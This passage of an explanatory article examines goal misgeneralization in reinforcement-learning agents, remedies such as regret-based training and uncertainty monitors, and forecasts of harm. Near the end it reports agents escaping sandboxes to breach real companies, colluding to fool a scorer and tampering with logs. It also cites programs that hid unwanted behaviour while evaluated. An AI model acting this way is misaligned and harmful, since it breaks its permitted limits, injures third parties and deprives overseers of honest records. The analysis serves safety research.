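The version with the cheese on a dish shows how much the input can influence which goal an agent learns. The researchers had repeated the dish's position in six input layers and the cheese's in only one, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they gave the dish a single layer, even standard training was fairly resistant to the failure when only a small share of levels was informative. The extra layers didn't change the rules or the reward, but they made standard training much more likely to produce an agent that followed the dish. This supports the idea that networks learn whichever cue is easier to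 pick up, which the original CoinRun and maze experiments had not tested directly.

### Where minimax regret training fell short

The largest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than standard training. An agent that collects unnecessary keys wastes time, but the estimate can detect this only if the agent has previously done better in the same level. Levels with many keys and few chests rarely give a high reward by chance, so the best recorded reward was often low and the estimated regret was small. The opponent therefore ignored the levels that the agent most needed to train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best possible reward.

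The methods also need at least some informative levels. Every method had more difficulty finding them as they became rarer, and when there were none, the main version of ACCEL could not create any. Another version, which could move the cheese anywhere, prevented the failure even when the original training levels always had the cheese in the corner. It could do this because the designers had supplied the missing variation through the editing rules.

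Even successful agents had blind spots, which were particular cheese positions that they failed to reach. An average over random positions can hide these.

Training for longer helped standard methods a little. In the dish game with 0.1% informative levels, agents gradually stopped following the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of informative levels, standard training for 1.5 billion steps was still less effective than most of the regret-based methods were within 200 million. In the two cheese games, each run of the regret-based methods took around 80 minutes instead of 40 because they also had to evaluate candidate levels.

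### Learning more than one possible reward

A designer may have no reward signal in the unfamiliar levels. Armstrong and colleagues studied this case in CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. Their agent trained with the coin at the end of each level. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 timesteps.

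The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then maximised the average of the two hypothesised rewards. For another agent, a person looked at an example image for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. That agent then trained for 100,000 more timesteps using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

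| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Above the simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Average of the two hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With 50,000 test levels per agent, differences this large are not sampling error. The agent with human help also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. But it missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the percentages do not distinguish levels where it died from levels where it passed the coin. Since the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily check how it found the two hypotheses or whether it would find the right ones in a more complex game.

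In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behaviour. GPT-4 identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable in 80% of queries. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of its attempts, and trained a reward model on those comparisons. This reward model replaced the original reward for the rest of training.

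The agent trained further only on the original mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right. On unfamiliar mazes, it earned more reward than the standard agent for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and about the same for the other three. The new reward did not help when the cheese was always in the corner during training, because an agent that ignored the cheese and went to the corner would still reach it in every training maze.

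### Whether uncertainty gives a warning

Another approach leaves the agent's goal as it is and has the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several rules for when a CoinRun agent should ask a supervisor for help. Asking consistently improved performance, but under the rules that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake.

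Trinh and colleagues also found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, which would explain the delay. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the internal state when the agent sees image $s$, and let $u$ be any measure of uncertainty calculated from it. If moving the coin from image $s$ to image $s'$ does not change the internal state, then

$$\Phi(s) = \Phi(s') \quad \text{implies} \quad u(\Phi(s)) = u(\Phi(s'))$$

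No choice of $u$ or threshold for asking can detect the difference. The agent runs past the coin as confidently as in training. Its uncertainty may rise only later, perhaps when it stands at the end wall in an episode that should already have ended.

That agent seems to have failed at detecting the moved coin rather than at valuing it. This may not be true of every CoinRun agent, since OpenAI's network had a feature that responded to coins. The maze network detected cheese that it then ignored, so its internal state contained a sign of the conflict. A monitor might compare the cheese's position with the agent's direction of movement, but its designers would need to know that the cheese was what mattered. Measuring uncertainty about the next action might not reveal the conflict, because an agent can detect the cheese and still assign a high probability to moving toward the corner.

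Uncertainty may be a better warning of a perceptual distractor failure, because a strange background can push many of the network's features outside their usual range. But it is still not reliable, since the estimate of success from OpenAI's network went up when the network mistook a background shape for a coin.

Disagreement about goals could give an earlier warning than doubt about actions. The two reward hypotheses in the study by Armstrong and colleagues lead to different routes once the coin is no longer at the end of the level, so an agent that kept both could ask for guidance before it passed the coin. Comparing separately trained agents might give a similar warning, but only if they had learned different goals. In the five-by-five maze, where different seeds produced different preferences, some of the agents would have disagreed. In CoinRun, agents from all ten seeds tended to run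 past the moved coin, so they would mostly have agreed on the wrong action.

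## What the distinction adds to forecasts of harm

People who forecast harm from AI care about goal misgeneralization mainly because of one claim: an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can steer towards a bad outcome. The claim contains four predictions, and each needs its own evidence:

- A wrong goal does more damage than a loss of skill.
- Errors from a wrong goal go in the same direction each time, while errors from a loss of skill are scattered.
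- As systems become more capable, failures of skill become rarer but wrong goals do more damage.
- Ordinary tests reveal a loss of skill but miss a wrong goal.

### Severity and what the agent controls

The games give mixed evidence on how harmful a wrong goal is. The sphere agent scored far worse by following a bad guide than it would have by standing still, and Shah and colleagues use this to argue that a wrong goal can be worse than random behaviour. But a CoinRun agent loses the same reward whether it dies or runs past the coin, and the Monster Gridworld agent that collected too many shields only missed some apples.

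The tree-chopping game gives stronger support. In the main experiment, the agent eventually recovered from cutting down too many trees because a few grew back. Shah and colleagues also ran a version in which trees could not grow back once they were all gone. The agent still cut down every tree, and nothing it learned afterwards could restore them.

Incompetence is harmless in that game because the trees survive if the agent does nothing useful, but a moving car can kill someone by failing to react.

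The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated such a case, a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using its record of her earlier movement, and it never correctly predicted her path.

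The car had separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route, whereas an end-to-end reinforcement learning agent would use one trained network to turn sensor readings into driving commands. The Board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The crash therefore shows that a perceptual error can be fatal when a system controls something heavy and fast and its supervisor is not paying attention, but it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning agents will fail in this way.

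The type of failure therefore does not predict severity well on its own. A CoinRun agent can waste only an episode of a game, whatever its goal. A forecaster also needs to know what the system controls, what happens if it does nothing, and whether anyone can stop it or reverse what it does.

### Why better planning can make a wrong goal worse

The distinction is more useful for predicting what happens as systems improve. Ngo and colleagues argue that better predictions make a planning agent less prone to incompetent mistakes but better at reaching a wrong goal. One such agent, PlaNet, generates many sequences of actions, uses a transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, to predict where each leads and a reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, to score the results, and then refines its plan. Improving only the transition model would leave any bias in the reward model unchanged. Ngo and colleagues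 conclude that measures that usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a system achieves what it is aiming for with probability $q$. In a share $w$ of situations, its learned goal conflicts with the intended one, and achieving it does damage $h$. In the others, achieving it brings a benefit $b$. If the system fails to achieve its aim, the damage is $a$. The average result is

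$$E = q\,[(1-w)\,b - w\,h] - (1-q)\,a$$

so making the system more skilful improves the result only if

$$(1-w)\,b + a > w\,h$$

With invented values of $b = 1$, $h = 50$ and $a = 0$, greater skill makes the average result worse once the goals conflict in more than about 2% of situations. If incompetence is as damaging as the wrong goal ($a = 50$), greater skill helps unless the goals conflict every time. A safer fallback, such as stopping when something goes wrong, reduces $a$ and so improves the average result unless the system is perfectly skilled, but it also reduces the benefit of greater skill.

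The calculation assumes that $w$ and $h$ stay the same as the system improves, but both may change. People tend to give more responsibility to systems that work well, which would raise $h$. Further training could correct the goal, which would lower $w$. The tree-chopping agent did more damage as its skill grew, then less as continued rewards taught it to leave scarce trees standing. An agent that stops learning once it is in use would not get that correction.

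### What happens when a system optimizes an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related result about incomplete reward functions. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to increase all of them indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase it.

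One of their examples is a content recommender. The person cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming no value can fall below zero.

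| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and the true total rise together. But the system has an incentive to go past the middle row, because it can still raise revenue and engagement by taking resources from the other two. A forecaster who saw only the early improvement would draw the wrong conclusion.

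The theorem generalises this. Let $U(s)$ be the person's utility in state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that the state is possible. The main condition is that

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, and for any level of utility $u$, optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or lower, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

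The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among states where utility is at least $u$. From there, the robot can slightly reduce an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to increase one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$. A robot that keeps raising its proxy score must therefore end up in states where utility is below $u$.

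The theorem applies to goal misgeneralization only by analogy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an incomplete reward, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward is correct. A learned proxy goal could take the place of the incomplete reward in the proof, but only if the agent pursues it without limit. A mouse that goes to the corner of a maze has nothing more to gain once it arrives. The agent that collects every key comes closer to unlimited pursuit, though each level contains only a few keys. The theorem supports a forecast of growing harm only for systems with open-ended goals and access to resources that people need for other things.

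Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. In the example above, keeping diversity and well-being at 6 would let the other two rise to about 3.7 each, for a true total of 19.5. The other is to update the proxy regularly, so that it covers what the person currently values most. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond.

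A proxy is harder to update when it is a goal the agent has learned, because the designer cannot rewrite it directly and has to find training situations that change what the agent pursues.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews limits on optimization power as one way to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives. Such limits make sense when a capable system has the wrong objective, but they could make a perceptual failure worse if they leave the system less able to recognise what is in front of it.

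### Whether errors go in one direction

A wrong goal should produce consistent errors, at least within one trained model. To check this, a forecaster needs to know whether a single model makes the same error each time it attempts a task.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this in language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

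$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence increased with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to require longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially less consistent but about equally accurate. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may have several wrong answers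 that only a long argument can make plausible.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

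From these results, they predicted that failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They made an exception for badly specified rewards, which could cause consistent errors even in very capable models.

### What the measure can and cannot predict

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this prediction does not follow, partly because bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the program they were copying, not because they had a different objective.

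Perceptual failures can also produce bias, since an agent that cannot detect buzzsaws would make systematic mistakes. High bias therefore does not establish goal misgeneralization.

Low bias also does not rule out a dangerous goal. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error would be inconsistent, but it might still pursue a harmful goal.

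The formula for the programming tasks makes the problem easier to see. If a model's code passes a particular test in a share $p$ of its runs, then

$$\text{error} = 1-p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)$$

and the error-incoherence for that test is simply $p$. A test that the model passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that it passes in 3 of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.1. Any rare failure therefore counts as inconsistent, whatever caused it. If a model deliberately wrote faulty code in 3 of its 30 runs, it would score 0.9, even if it had pursued a harmful plan competently in each of the three.

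In a reply posted below the critique, the research team accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team also acknowledged that it had not studied whether errors are consistent within a single run, which may matter more for harm. An agent that competently pursues a bad outcome for several days needs to be consistent only during those days.

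In a later revision of their summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model size and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. They tested frontier models from summer 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Even a small bias can matter if a system acts many times. Suppose each action shifts some quantity in the wrong direction by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The system's error-incoherence is $1/(0.01 + 1)$, or about 0.99. Over 10,000 independent actions, the systematic shifts add up to 1,000, while the random ones typically come to about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The bias causes most of the total error even though it accounts for only about 1% of the expected squared error in each action. This applies to harms that accumulate and can cancel out, such as small distortions in a market.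 Inconsistent errors can still do great damage when the harm cannot be cancelled out, as in a fatal crash.

The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from up to 32 attempts by o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts, but bias did not fall. Repeating a task and combining the results can reduce errors that vary between attempts, but it won't correct a wrong goal that appears in every attempt. Repeating the task is also often impossible once the first attempt has changed the environment.

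Unlike a cue-conflict test, these experiments did not separate a proxy from the intended goal. They support a forecast that models will fail less predictably on longer tasks, but they provide little evidence about how often a competent model will pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions.

### What ordinary tests miss

A test that resembles training can miss a perceptual failure as easily as a wrong goal. For example, the agent played ordinary games of Boxing without any sign that it would fail when its boxer turned red. To find either kind of failure, testers have to change the part of the environment that triggers it.

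The two kinds of failure differ more once a system is in use. An agent that has lost its skill often looks broken, so someone may stop it, but one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may seem to be working, like the agent that opened chests while collecting keys it did not need.

A more capable system could also behave differently when people are testing it. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment on digital organisms, small programs that evolve in a simulation. The organisms evolved to detect when they were being evaluated, and stopped their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. Ngo and colleagues discuss the experiment in connection with reward hacking, but a system with a misgeneralized goal could hide that goal in the same way if it could tell when it was being tested.

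### Mistaken beliefs and unintended aims in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, tests whether models can exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated computing environments called sandboxes.

Early accounts suggested that the agents did not intend to cause harm. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation and may not have regarded this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted with some caution. OpenAI described the agents as trying to solve the evaluation.

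Later evidence makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised the findings in a post of the same title. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat throughout ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and sometimes tried to tamper with logs.

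A false belief about the environment and an unintended aim lead to different predictions. If an agent attacks a real company only because it believes the company's systems are part of the exercise, it should stop when it learns that they are real. If it aims to get a high score by any available means, learning this may not change its behaviour. Attempts to alter logs fit an unintended aim better, because an agent that believed its actions were permitted would have little reason to change the record of them. At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, so some of the agents had enough information to recognise a problem.

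The behaviour is evidence of an unintended aim, but it does not establish goal misgeneralization. It would be reward hacking if OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for fooling a scoring system. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to check whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

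Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations raise the same question about what the models believed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. If a test's instructions imply that every system a model can reach is a permitted target, a model that attacks a real one may have misunderstood the situation rather than pursued a wrong goal. Investigators could check this by comparing runs in which the model saw clear evidence that the target was real with runs in which it did not. If the model stopped whenever it saw that evidence, correcting the test would probably prevent the harm, but if it recognised the evidence and continued, the underlying problem would remain even after the test was corrected.

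The OpenAI case also complicates the prediction that wrong goals stay hidden. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents communicated with one another in an unexpected way in May, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or did not act on them. The behaviour was visible beforehand, so better tests alone might not have prevented the breach.

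### What one observed failure allows a forecaster to predict

The table assumes that researchers have already diagnosed the failure, which the disputes over definitions can make difficult.

| Observed failure | Reasonable prediction | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distractor failure | Similar errors will occur when the distractor returns, and the damage will depend on what the system controls | That the system has a harmful goal, or that it will cope with other distractors after a repair |
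| Inconsistent errors on long tasks | Results will vary between attempts, and combining attempts will help where the actions are reversible | That the model never competently pursues a harmful goal, or that larger models will be less consistent |
| Goal misgeneralization in a cue-conflict test | The system will often pursue the proxy in similar situations, and greater skill alone will not correct it | That it will pursue the same proxy in very different environments, or seek resources without limit |
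| Unwanted behaviour that training rewarded | More training with the same reward will probably strengthen the behaviour | That correcting the reward will remove what the system has already learned |
| Harm caused by a false belief about the environment | The harm can recur wherever the system receives the same misleading information | That the system will stop when it learns the truth |
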